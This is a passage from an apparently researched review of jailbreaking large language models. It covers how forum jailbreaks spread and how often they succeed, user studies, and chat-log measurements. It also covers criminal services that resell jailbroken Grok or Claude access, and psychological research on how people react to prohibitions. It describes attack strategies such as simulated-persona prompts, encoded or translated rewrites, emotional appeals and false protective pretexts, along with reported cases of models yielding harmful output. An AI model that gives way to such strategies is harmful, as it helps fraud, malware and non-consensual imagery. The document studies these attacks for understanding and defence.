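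In 2023, someone would typically post a jailbreak on Reddit or Discord, other people would alter it and copy it to other sites over several weeks, and OpenAI would eventually block the familiar wording. People could then reword the prompt to get it working again or switch to a different one. The DAN cluster stopped spreading after October 2023, which the researchers think may be due to patching, though people may have preferred newer prompts by then.

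### How often forum jailbreaks work

The 68.5% success rate is for the most copied jailbreaks of the year. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a wider selection and got much lower success rates. They collected 448 jailbreaks from similar sources, leaving out those that forum users had voted down, and wrote 161 requests that broke OpenAI's policies. People graded the answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2.

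Yu and colleagues used a generous standard, counting anything short of an outright refusal as a success, but average success rates were still only 20% to 29%, depending on the type of jailbreak. Prompts that asked the model to simulate a different AI system, or that mixed several strategies, did best. Longer prompts did somewhat better than short ones, unlike in the tests by Shen and colleagues. Only four of the 448 prompts worked well enough across requests and models for the researchers to call them universal, with average success rates above 50%.

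By 2025, success rates seem to have been lower still. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) used software to monitor Reddit, Discord, X, GitHub and security forums between January and May 2025 and pick out posts that seemed to describe attacks on language models. After removing near-duplicates, they had 198 prompts, of which 42.9% came from Discord, 31.3% from Reddit, 18.2% from GitHub and 7.6% from security forums.

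At one point, Gasmi and colleagues describe the Discord share as "first-seen jailbreaks". But they took a single snapshot and didn't follow prompts from one platform to another, so they can't tell where each prompt first appeared. The share also depends on which platforms researchers monitor. Of the jailbreaks Shen and colleagues collected in 2023, 33% came from Discord and 36% from websites such as FlowGPT. Gasmi and colleagues didn't monitor websites of that kind, so their figures can't show whether the earlier shift lasted.

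Researchers took prompts from sources including Discord, Reddit and GitHub and rewrote each one in 71 ways, for example by translating it, encoding it or adding an emotional appeal. They then tried the results on nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models produced harmful content in 2.0% of tests, refused in 52.9% and gave partial or ambiguous answers in 44.9%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 produced harmful content least often (0.6%) and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet most often (4.1%). Emotional and social appeals generally worked better than technical disguises. Prompts from Discord succeeded slightly more often (2.8%) than those from Reddit (2.1%) or GitHub (1.3%).

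The 2.0% figure is only a rough guide. Elsewhere in the paper, Gasmi and colleagues analyse 22,152 tests and report success rates of 11% for prompts they scored as low risk and 17% for those scored as moderate risk. They don't reconcile these rates with the 2.0% figure.

Most people who post jailbreaks could be reporting their results truthfully, even though the average success rate is low. A poster who says that a prompt works may mean that it worked once, on one model, for one request. Gasmi and colleagues ran over 600 tests per prompt (71 versions on nine models), so a prompt with a 2% success rate would still have worked about a dozen times. Someone who tried it repeatedly could post a real screenshot of the best result.

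The tests also differed from what the posters had done. The researchers measured success on their own rewritten versions of the prompts, and the rewriting probably broke some that had worked as posted. Developers may have blocked others before the tests. Posters may well have counted some of the partial answers as successes.

Somebody who claims on a forum that a jailbreak works may well have seen it work, but other users can't count on the same result. Forum users seem to know this, since Shen and colleagues found that the comments under shared jailbreaks were often about whether they worked at all. Developers can't judge the danger well by counting the jailbreaks in circulation, because most are unreliable and a handful work far better than the rest. A low average success rate is not much comfort either, since a determined user can keep trying until something works.

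### How much expertise matters

Studies of shared prompts don't show how people come up with them. Yu and colleagues therefore asked 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They recruited 50 men and 42 women through social media and word of mouth, and nearly two-thirds were aged 18 to 25. All had used ChatGPT before. The researchers balanced the sample equally between "novices", who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at 5 or below on a scale of 1 to 10, and "experts", who rated it higher. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

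Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted, and each received a $15 gift card. The researchers explained what a jailbreak was but showed no examples. They then graded every answer from 0 for a refusal to 3 for a detailed response.

Many people without experience can jailbreak a model of that generation, but experience clearly helped. Yu and colleagues write in their summary that users "often succeeded" whatever their expertise. In the detailed results, however, experts were more likely to get the informative answers that earned a 2 or 3, and more likely to succeed several times with different approaches. Some novices failed at every attempt.

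Much of the experts' advantage seems to have come from knowing which jailbreaks were already on the internet. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by asking directly for the fake story, which never worked, and 21 then made minor changes such as telling the model to ignore its restrictions, which didn't work either. Only 11 experts asked directly. Most experts imitated existing jailbreaks, and some even copied the characters' names. Public collections therefore help people who would not have invented a jailbreak themselves, even when the exact prompts no longer work.

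Novices who got past the first refusals were more inventive than the experts, perhaps because they had fewer examples in mind. Some of them claimed that an answer would protect someone from harm, a type of deception the researchers had not seen in their collection. Everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer.

Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference to participants' best scores. But when Yu and colleagues had a language model automatically revise 766 failed attempts from the study, 729 of them ended up producing a fake news story. Automation could make the user's skill matter less.

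The study has limits. Participants rated their own expertise, and fake news is easier to get from a model than, say, instructions for making a weapon. Researchers also asked and paid participants to try, so we can't infer how many people would persist after a refusal in ordinary life.

In an open-ended survey afterwards, 53 of the 92 participants called for stronger security measures and regulation, and eight said they trusted language models less. This suggests that people who have just got around a safeguard may still think it should exist. But these participants had no need for the fake story, and might have felt differently if the chatbot had refused something they wanted.

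### Attempts in ordinary conversations

Forum collections contain only prompts that someone thought worth sharing. Researchers can use large public sets of chat logs to find out what people type when they aren't writing for an audience. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combined six of these sets, for a total of 2.2 million conversations. About 92% came from general users. The rest came from two events at the DEF CON hacking convention and from ShareGPT, a now-discontinued site where people posted their wildest chats.

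The researchers defined jailbreaks in an unusual way, using software that scores text for toxicity, meaning abusive or offensive language. They counted a conversation as an attempt if the user's messages scored above a threshold, and as a successful attempt if the model's replies did too. They ignored the user's intent because it is hard to measure. By this definition, about 5% of the conversations were jailbreak attempts, and about a third of those succeeded.

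As a result, a user can count as a jailbreaker for swearing at a chatbot or for requesting an explicit story on a service that allows it. A user who politely tricks a model into writing a computer virus doesn't count, because nothing in the conversation sounds offensive. The 5% is best understood as the share of conversations in which the user sent offensive messages. The true share of jailbreak attempts could be higher or lower.

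The figure from the logs is a share of conversations, so it is compatible with the much higher figure in Grosse and Ebert's British survey, which counted people who had ever tried to get past a refusal. Someone who tries once in a hundred conversations is included in the survey's total but adds very little to the share in the logs.

Creo and colleagues mainly examined whether jailbreak attempts are more complex than normal conversations. They compared about 104,000 conversations on a dozen measures, including length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text is to a language model. Nearly all the differences were negligible. The largest was in length. If you picked one successful attempt and one normal conversation at random, the attempt would have the longer messages about 60% of the time. Data from specialised communities and from general users also differed little.

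The researchers go too far when they conclude that human jailbreakers are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity and that there is no escalating arms race with developers. If many of the supposed attempts are just rude messages, they would naturally resemble normal conversation. A clever jailbreak can also be short and plainly worded, so measures of how text is built may miss what makes it clever. Shen and colleagues studied prompts that users themselves had labelled as jailbreaks and found that these were longer than ordinary prompts and getting longer.

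Creo and colleagues also found that users' messages in the logs stayed about as toxic over time, but the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023 and largely stayed that way. They credit updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Yet the shared jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested worked almost as well on the June version of GPT-3.5 as on the March one. If the update was the cause, it probably made the model better at handling ordinary offensive messages, which are much more common than jailbreaks copied from a forum.

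Judging by the logs, most attempts by ordinary users are simple. Novices in the study by Yu and colleagues likewise usually began by asking directly and then changed a few words. A safeguard that stops only simple attempts may therefore stop a large share of the people who try, but do little against the few who know the best techniques.

### The closure of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

r/ChatGPTJailbreak, the largest forum in this history, grew from about 13,000 members in 2023 to more than 229,000 in December 2025, when Reddit banned it. The technology news site PiunikaWeb (2025) reported the ban on 18 December and noted that members had received no warning. Reddit's notice cited Rule 8, which prohibits interfering with the normal use of the site.

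Reddit's exact reasons are unclear. WIRED's *Google's and OpenAI's Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* describes a thread on the forum in which someone posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to put her in a bikini. Another user replied with a fake image that did so. Reddit removed the request and the image after WIRED asked about them, and a spokesperson pointed to the site's ban on intimate images made without consent. But Rule 8 is a different rule, and PiunikaWeb mentions speculation that Reddit was protecting its data deals with AI companies. The forum by then included users whose purposes were much less innocent than the curiosity and fun that experts described in early 2023.

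Other platforms were also becoming less welcoming to jailbreakers. PiunikaWeb reported that X's new terms, effective 15 January 2026, forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection intended to override safety controls, and that users who break this rule can lose their accounts. Jailbreak sites have also faded without being banned. JailbreakChat, where users voted on which jailbreaks worked, stopped updating in May 2023.

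There is little evidence about where the Reddit members went. According to PiunikaWeb, they were filling up Discord servers and some people were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, but the site gives no source or numbers. A similar forum now exists at chatgptjailbreak.tech. It runs on Lemmy, software that lets anyone host a Reddit-like forum on their own server. URLert, a website security scanner, lists it as low-traffic and ranks it about 1.8 millionth in popularity. If this is the successor, most of the 229,000 members don't seem to have followed, though many had probably joined years earlier and stopped reading.

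Jailbreakers use different platforms for different purposes, according to Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a company that tracks online threats. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, he says people discover jailbreaks on the anonymous message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell things on Telegram, where the trade is more criminal. They use X to advertise and link to the other platforms, although Aliapoulios calls this last point a subjective impression. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of people who make fake sexual images of others without consent, also found jailbroken general-purpose models among the tools that users discussed in a 4chan thread. On Reddit, it mostly found people promoting commercial apps.

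Nobody seems to have measured whether the Reddit ban reduced jailbreaking. It presumably made jailbreaks harder to find for casual users, who may not look much further, but committed users may only have moved their conversation somewhere less visible. The Discord cluster whose users asked each other to keep quiet stayed off Reddit for almost five months. Developers read public forums too, so if more jailbreaks now spread that way, developers will learn about them later, which could weaken safeguards.

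### What texts reveal about motive

Shared jailbreaks are usually weak evidence of why anyone wants them, because they are typically templates posted without the requests that users add. Shen and colleagues had to use GPT-4 to generate the prohibited questions for their tests, so their success rates show what the jailbreaks could have been used for, not what people did with them. The researchers call the accounts that posted jailbreaks "adversarial" or "malicious", but they had no evidence of malice beyond the posts themselves.

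The wording of some templates suggests why people used them. Prompts in one large cluster of the 2023 collection told the model to swear in every sentence. When the researchers combined one of these prompts with a question about joint pain, the answer was rude and useless as medical advice, which suggests that people used such prompts for amusement. A prompt from another cluster made the model refuse to write campaign emails because its "sole purpose is satisfying men's desires". The person who wrote that prompt presumably wanted sexual role-play.

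Where a jailbreak is posted can be better evidence of intent than its text. Participants in the 4chan thread had gathered specifically to make sexual images of people without their consent, so there is little doubt about what they wanted from a jailbroken model. On a general forum like r/ChatGPTJailbreak, somebody could post the same technique as a joke, a warning or an offer of help, and a reader could use it for something else.

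Chat logs include the request, but the motive can still be ambiguous because people lie to chatbots to jailbreak them. One participant in the study by Yu and colleagues told the model that they needed examples of fake news so they could tell it from real news. A teacher preparing a lesson on misinformation might write the same thing sincerely. If the model accepts such explanations, people will invent them, and if it rejects them, it will also refuse people who are telling the truth. Researchers who read the log later can't tell true explanations from invented ones any better than the model could.

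Asking people directly avoids this problem, provided the questions allow for the right answers. Grosse and Ebert planned to offer their survey respondents only two motives. Volunteers testing the questionnaire suggested a third, exploring the chatbot's limits, which became the most common answer.

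## Criminal use and the trade in jailbroken access

Most evidence about people who jailbreak models for gain or to do harm comes from AI companies, which can read what their own users type, from security firms, which investigate attacks and try out criminal services, and from academics who study criminal forums.

Some criminals jailbreak a model for their own use. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian-speaking fraudster who spent five years running a pro-Trump Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers. From September 2025, the fraudster used a jailbroken version of Google's Gemini to write posts, set up servers, work out victims' likely passwords and run a chatbot, as part of a scheme involving stolen logins and cryptocurrency fraud. Most chatbots will write political posts or help set up servers without a jailbreak, so the fraudster probably needed one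 for only some of this work.

Account bans are a weak obstacle to criminals. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company banned ChatGPT accounts used to help develop malware, including a program for controlling someone else's computer remotely. OpenAI believed one Russian-speaking operator was managing several of these accounts at once.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) collects cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to estimate "uplift", meaning how much more harm people did with AI than they would have without it. But a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, points out that Anthropic can see only the misuse of its own models. Skilled attackers may choose other models to avoid being seen by Anthropic.

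### Jailbroken access as a product

Other criminals sell access to a chatbot that will answer anything. Security firms described three such products in the summer of 2026.

Kriminal.ai operates on the open web, and anyone can find it through Google. According to *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, a report by the security company ThreatDown, it has a free plan and four paid ones, from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800. Customers pay in cryptocurrency and can buy extras, such as a dossier on a person for 55 to 90 cents. ThreatDown doesn't identify the operators. The site advertises more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages sent, but SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) warns that these figures come from the seller. Even if they are accurate, they average eight messages per user, so most users can't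 have used the service much.

Kriminal's sellers claimed that it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API" (an API lets other companies' software use a model), but ThreatDown found that the website's code listed xAI's Grok as the main model. The code also linked to the page where xAI's customers top up their credit. When the researchers asked the chatbot what it was, it answered that it was Grok.

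SecureWorld considers this finding strong because two methods led to the same company. The code listed Grok 3 models while the chatbot's replies named Grok 4, but chatbots are often wrong about their version. The evidence that Kriminal also uses Anthropic's Claude is weaker. The code lists Claude as an option for long documents but doesn't show how the operators got access to it, and the chatbot's replies didn't confirm its use.

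ThreatDown argues that Kriminal is hard to shut down because each company it relies on, such as the web host or the payment processor, sees only a fragment of the operation. This seems less true of xAI. If Grok is Kriminal's main model, xAI receives most of the customers' requests along with the jailbreak, so it is much better placed than a payment processor to notice the abuse.

The second product, Luciferus, probably doesn't involve a jailbreak. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found it advertised on the Exploit forum on 24 August. The seller, Optimus_Prime, had joined in April and offered subscriptions at $35, $55 and $75 a month. The Luciferus website listed different plans at $22 to about $47, and Sophos couldn't explain the discrepancy.

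Optimus_Prime claimed to have a proprietary model, but Sophos thought, with low confidence, that it was based on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sophos confirmed that Luciferus would answer a direct request for malware, though it didn't run the code to see if it worked. Markovic reports nothing about customers.

In the third case, someone moved from sharing jailbreaks to marketing a product. Maor (2026), in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, describes a Russian-speaking forum member called Trim. In March 2026, Trim posted a guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus, saying that their income depended on these methods and that they were sharing them to earn the forum's trust. In June, Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a tool that looks for security flaws in websites. It combined jailbroken Claude with the open-weight model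 GLM-5 and 14 conventional scanning programs. According to Maor, Trim accessed Claude with a $4 key from an unauthorised reseller.

Maor, who works for the security company Cato Networks, calls the tool "commercially deployed". In *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, Mascellino (2026) also describes Trim as selling it. Neither gives a price, and both report that Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers. Maor adds that Trim was looking for partners to help make money from the tool. Trim may not have had any paying customers yet. It is also unclear how much Claude added to the conventional scanners.

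None of the three products has an independently confirmed paying customer, except perhaps the researchers who tested them. They fit a longer pattern. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reported in 2025 that a supposedly new criminal model was Grok with added instructions. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, found that many such services are short-lived, deceptive or rebranded, but demand for them is real.

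### How much criminals use these tools

Forum discussions are a useful check on the claims of sellers and security companies. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) covers 163 relevant discussions from January to July 2025, found by searching a commercial collection of posts from crime forums. Forum members mentioned 27 AI products made for crime, 21 of them only once or twice. Some members warned others that the products were scams. Members often discussed jailbreaking mainstream models and shared ready-made prompts and academic papers about it.

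The researchers concluded that most criminals were still at the stage of "experimental curiosity". They acknowledged that some posters may have been undercover analysts, and that people with a profitable method might keep it to themselves. One of the researchers works for Flare, the company that supplied the posts.

Security companies can take a product more seriously than its intended customers do. When somebody promoted a service named Nytheon AI on a hacking forum in April 2025, another member replied that the post read like "an AI-generated press release for vaporware", meaning software that doesn't exist. Seven weeks later, Cato Networks (2025) published a detailed account of Nytheon's features and compared its update notes to a product roadmap. The service evidently existed, so the forum member was too dismissive, but a list of features isn't evidence that criminals found it useful.

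Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used a much larger sample in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. They started with 97,895 AI-related discussions from November 2022 to December 2025, read about 3,200 closely, and later added material up to July 2026. Many people asked for free access to criminal chatbots, but hardly anyone described succeeding with one. When the supposed developers of one well-known product left the market, they admitted that it was just an unrestricted chatbot and that anyone could get the same results with a familiar jailbreak.

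Hughes and colleagues think this is partly because most cybercrime doesn't require much programming. Beginners can already get attack scripts from forums, and they gained little from asking a chatbot to write new ones. Experienced programmers used AI mostly for routine code, which doesn't require a jailbreak. AI was more useful for schemes that already depended on producing text and images in bulk, such as spam websites, social media bots and romance scams.

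The forum posts also suggest that safeguards hindered criminals. From late 2024, members complained that jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. In 2026 the methods they discussed were becoming more elaborate. Hughes and colleagues call this compelling evidence that safeguards add enough trouble and cost to limit large-scale misuse, even though determined people get past them. However, the evidence is indirect and comes from open forums, where frustrated beginners have more reason to post than people with working methods.

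A third study also suggests limited interest. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) examined discussions of fraud on Dread, a dark-web forum, and found AI-related terms in 0.40% of posts and 0.27% of comments. The names of criminal models such as WormGPT appeared 109 times. Mentions are a poor measure of use, since a fraudster can use a chatbot every day without mentioning it.

These findings may already be out of date. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were using software, originally designed for red teaming, that lets AI agents carry out parts of an attack. The agency said the attackers were working faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale, but weren't exploiting any new kinds of weakness.

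Hughes and colleagues' data end in July, before this rise. Even if they were right that AI had caused no major disruption, that could have changed by November. The attackers the NCSC was tracking may also not be the people who post on open forums. So the forum studies are good evidence that many advertised criminal chatbots disappointed their users, but weaker evidence about what the most capable criminals can do with AI.

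Security companies have the opposite bias. They choose which cases to publish, and they sell protection against the threats they describe. ThreatDown's article on Kriminal, for example, ends by promoting a longer report with the warning that readers have "six months to prepare". That doesn't make its technical findings wrong, but such articles can't show how common these cases are. Criminals who neither get caught nor talk about their methods are missing from all these sources.

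### Resold accounts and open-weight models

When a chatbot refuses a criminal's request, the criminal can look for a jailbreak, buy jailbroken access from someone else or switch to an open-weight model. The choice depends on price, quality and the risk of getting caught, so making one option harder may just push criminals towards another.

Jailbreaking a mainstream chatbot gives a criminal access to a strong model, but the method may soon stop working and the chatbot's developer may be watching. Members of the forums that Dupont and colleagues studied generally believed that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the police, and they advised each other to remove identifying details from their prompts.

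Resold access is often just a stolen or fraudulently obtained account. Dupont and colleagues found a seller offering Google accounts with a $250-a-month AI subscription for $80 each. Such an account saves the buyer money and hides their identity, but the model still refuses the same requests, so the buyer may also need a jailbreak. If the company bans the account, the buyer loses $80 and can get another. Services such as Kriminal also do the jailbreaking for a fee.

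Buyers have their own reasons to be wary. Hughes and colleagues saw scams involving fake access to Claude increase notably in 2026. Forum members also worried that a criminal chatbot might be a police trap or secretly copy whatever they stole. Dupont and colleagues suggest that police could exploit this distrust by flooding the market with bogus products.

An open-weight model avoids most of these problems because people can run it privately and without refusals, as many hobbyists do for harmless reasons. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, stresses in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that such a release can't be undone, because people can keep copying the model. Someone without a powerful computer can rent one. Trim told forum members that a server able to run an uncensored version of GLM-5 cost $3 an hour.

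The main drawback of offline models is their lower quality. Hughes and colleagues describe the ones that forum members turned to as slower and much less useful than commercial models, and a member quoted by Dupont and colleagues told others that a model on a home computer would never give them "even 1%" of the speed and power of a commercial service. That was an exaggeration even in 2025, and open models have improved since. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, cites an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026. Kimi 2.5 was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks with leading commercial models released only one or two months earlier, but it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

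Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a security company's study of attackers' use of AI, describes an attacker who gave up on a model with safeguards and switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task. The NCSC attributed falling attack costs to attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Using an open model or a reseller does not necessarily involve a new jailbreak.

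Pliny is therefore partly right that blocking jailbreaks merely sends criminals to open models, though criminals who need the best models still lose capability by switching. AISI argues that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

### Forums for fake sexual images

Some people bypass safeguards to harm others rather than to make money, for example by creating fake sexual images of them. *It Takes a Forum* draws on 282,154 comments from 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, all from June to November 2025. The researchers analysed only the text and never viewed the images.

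The researchers identified six overlapping roles. Some people made images, some requested images or tools, some taught others, and some promoted commercial apps. "Socializers" mainly chatted and reacted, while "veterans" were long-standing members. Teachers wrote only 1.3% of the 4chan comments but may have had a large influence. Of 71 named users who started making images during the study, 40 had previously interacted with a teacher. The teaching may not have caused the change, since people already determined to make images would naturally ask for help. Over 95% of the comments were anonymous, so the researchers couldn't track most people over time.

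Users had a strong incentive to learn, because only 0.4% of the 17,702 requests for images succeeded. They mostly wanted tools they could run on their own computers. Grok and Stable Diffusion accounted for about a quarter of all mentions of models, which the researchers interpret as a sign of jailbreaking. But Stable Diffusion is open-weight, so its users don't need a jailbreak, and a mention of Grok doesn't show what someone did with it.

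On Reddit, the researchers found 3,683 posts and comments that named a commercial app for making fake nude images. Two-thirds included a referral link, which could earn the poster credits for more images. Only one of the 3,683 contained the word "consent". Promoters who were concerned about consent would presumably have used the word more often, although many of the messages were advertisements, which rarely discuss ethics, and people can talk about consent without using the word.

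Safeguards may limit this abuse even if they can't stop it. Hughes and colleagues found someone selling fake nude images for $1 each in 2023. They reason that people wouldn't pay if anyone could easily make such images, and suggest tracking the price over time as a rough measure of how well safeguards work.

### Whether fair rules would deter criminals

A company can win over a frustrated novelist or nurse by refusing fewer harmless requests, but a fraudster seeking profit has no evident reason to stop buying jailbroken access, since even a fair rule would forbid helping with fraud. The concerns that Dupont and colleagues describe among forum members were mostly practical, such as whether AI worked, whether sellers were honest and whether the police were watching.

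People making fake sexual images also seem to have responded more to penalties and loopholes than to the purpose of the rules. Some 4chan users moved their more extreme images to private groups because they believed US law didn't cover sharing there. On Reddit, promotion of the most popular app fell sharply after its owner changed the terms to allow it to take away users' credits.

The legitimacy of the rules could still affect criminal use indirectly, because criminals borrow from people with other motives. They copy published jailbreaks and read academic papers, and Trim said that part of AI Pentest Checker came from leaked instructions for Anthropic's Fable 5. If hobbyists thought the rules were fair and reported flaws privately, criminals would have less to copy. This would do little to stop criminals who can write their own jailbreaks, and nothing to stop those who already use open-weight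 models.

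## Experiments on how people respond to prohibitions

Psychologists and criminologists have long studied how people react to rules. Some of their theories imply that a chatbot's refusal will provoke users, while others imply that users will accept it if it seems fair or if getting round it is risky. Nearly all the evidence concerns laws, health advice and policing, so it offers only tentative guidance on how people respond to a chatbot's safeguards.

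### Reactance theory

Reactance theory, proposed by the American psychologist Jack Brehm in 1966, describes four steps. First, a person has to believe that they are free to do something, since someone who never expected a choice has no freedom to lose. Then something threatens that freedom, such as a ban, social pressure or even pushy advice. The threat puts the person into an unpleasant, aroused state called reactance. Finally, the person tries to get the freedom back.

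When a rule restricts a freedom, people can restore it directly by doing the forbidden thing, or indirectly by watching or encouraging others who break the rule. They can also turn their hostility on whoever made the rule. The forbidden thing often becomes more attractive too. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) cites research in which age limits on video games made the games more appealing to the young people they were supposed to protect.

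Their other examples include a study that found young Americans drank more after the legal drinking age went up. This example is less convincing, because evaluations of the higher drinking age have generally found that young people drank less and had fewer fatal crashes. Some people may still have drunk more out of reactance, but a rule can work overall even if it annoys a minority.

Researchers can't observe reactance directly, so they usually measure it by asking about anger and counting negative thoughts. Schumpe and Leander note that this has led some to doubt whether these methods measure a motive at all. The order of steps proposed by the theory has better support. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) reports an online experiment with 955 people in which that order fitted the data better than the logical alternatives.

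The effects are real but small. Across 33 studies, freedom-threatening language correlated with reactance at .20, and reactance correlated with being persuaded at −.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Each figure corresponds to about 4 or 5% of the variation between people. Being less persuaded by a message is also a much weaker response than doing the opposite of what it recommends.

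### "Should not" and "should"

The wording of a rule may affect how much reactance it causes. Psychologists at three British universities tested this in five experiments, comparing "you should not" with "you should" in advice that otherwise asked for much the same thing. For example, a doctor might tell someone they should drink within the government's safe limits, or that they should not exceed them. Participants imagined receiving the advice and rated their response from 1 to 7. In four experiments they rated reactance, using statements such as "I would feel like doing the opposite to what I am told", and in the other they rated how likely they were to follow the advice.

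| Participants | Subject of the advice | Rating | "Should not" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | Internet use | Reactance | 4.37 | 3.63 |
| 111 | Alcohol | Likelihood of following | 3.03 | 3.44 |
| 38 | Alcohol | Reactance | 4.18 | 3.27 |
| 83 | A health habit they named themselves | Reactance | 4.47 | 3.11 |
| 247 | Red meat (comparison group only) | Reactance | 3.91 | 3.35 |

In the second experiment, participants imagined hearing the advice from a doctor and from a family member. The wording made about twice as much difference when the advice came from the doctor. The psychologists suggest that people resent a prohibition more when it comes from someone with authority.

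In the third and fourth experiments, participants also rated how fair, legitimate and reasonable the advice was. Advice worded with "should not" scored lower in both, at 4.63 against 5.40 and 4.20 against 5.93. Once the psychologists accounted for these scores, the wording no longer predicted reactance. They concluded that prohibitions cause reactance partly because they seem less legitimate. But participants rated legitimacy and reactance in the same questionnaire, so feeling annoyed could also have led them to judge the advice unfair.

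In the fifth experiment, half the participants first wrote about a value that mattered to them, an exercise called self-affirmation. Among these people, "should not" caused no more reactance than "should". The psychologists found the difference shown in the table only in the comparison group, and found none when they analysed all the participants together.

The fourth experiment had the largest effects but a confusing design. Participants in the "should not" group named something they shouldn't do, and their answers included smoking and taking drugs. They then imagined a doctor who "told you to carry out the action you have indicated". Taken literally, a participant who named smoking was imagining a doctor telling them to smoke, which would probably seem illegitimate. The legitimacy scores in this group were more than twice as spread out as in the other group, as one would expect if only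 some participants took the wording literally.

The other experiments still point in the same direction, but they have limits too. The third assigned whole classes rather than individuals to each wording, and the first recruited fewer people than planned. Most participants were women, and many were students. None of the five measured behaviour. An earlier study by the same lead researcher did ask about behaviour and found that "should not" messages led heavy drinkers to drink more a week later, but it didn't measure reactance.

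A chatbot's refusal also differs somewhat from being told "you should not", because the chatbot mostly says what it won't do and leaves the user free to look elsewhere. A refusal with a lecture on why the user shouldn't want the answer is closer to what the psychologists tested.

### Certain and uncertain restrictions

Psychologists have a rival to reactance theory called rationalisation, the idea that people often talk themselves into liking whatever they are stuck with. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that the response depends on whether a restriction is absolute, meaning complete, certain and permanent. They pointed out that the classic reactance experiments used restrictions that weren't absolute. In one, participants wanted a record more after learning that they couldn't choose it as a gift, but they could still have bought it in a shop.

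In the first study, 76 undergraduates read that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. One group read nothing else. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The third read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Everyone then rated how much they supported lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them.

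Students who thought the law was certain viewed lower limits more favourably than those who had read nothing about a law (a standardised effect of 0.26). Students who thought it was only likely viewed them less favourably (−0.18), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Both effects came from people who drove often (0.41 and −0.40), and there was no clear effect among people who rarely drove.

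The students might have inferred that a law nobody opposed must be a good one. To rule this out, Laurin and colleagues ran a second study with 258 Americans. Half read about a US ban on using mobile phones while driving, and half read about the same ban in India. If people were only inferring how good the law was, the country shouldn't have mattered.

When a ban on phone use at the wheel was certain to pass, Americans who expected it at home cared less about using a phone while driving than those who read about such a ban in India. When the ban was uncertain, they cared more. It made no detectable difference whether officials were very likely or only fairly likely to pass it, so even a slim chance of escaping the ban seemed enough to make people care more. In the Association for Psychological Science article *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin explained that wanting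 the thing more makes sense "if there's a chance I can beat it", because it motivates people to fight.

The evidence for this appealing explanation is thin. The first study had three groups and the second had eight, with only about 25 to 32 people in each group, and several results were close to the threshold for significance. The studies measured opinions about driving rules, not whether anyone broke them. Laurin and colleagues also accept that some restrictions, such as a law letting the state arrange all marriages, would be too abhorrent to rationalise however certain they were.

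A large replication has also cast doubt on some of the older research behind the idea of rationalisation. In a standard experiment, people write an essay arguing against their own opinion, and those who feel they chose to write it are expected to change their minds more. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024) tested this with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories and didn't find the predicted effect of choice. This doesn't refute Laurin's studies, which used a different method, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on two small experiments from the same tradition.

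### Legitimacy, deterrence and defiance

According to deterrence theory, people will obey a rule if they expect to be caught breaking it and the penalty outweighs what they would gain. Deterrence works in some settings. Drivers put down their phones when they see a police car, and airlines can enforce smoking bans because cabins have smoke detectors and crew.

Tom Tyler, a psychologist at Yale Law School, argues that fear of punishment is a poor basis for everyday obedience. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, write that a threat works only while someone is watching, and that it can crowd out people's own reasons for behaving well. The authorities then need even more surveillance. Tyler's alternative is legitimacy, which consists of trust in the people in charge and a felt obligation to obey them. People who consider an authority legitimate will follow its rules unwatched,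 even rules they dislike.

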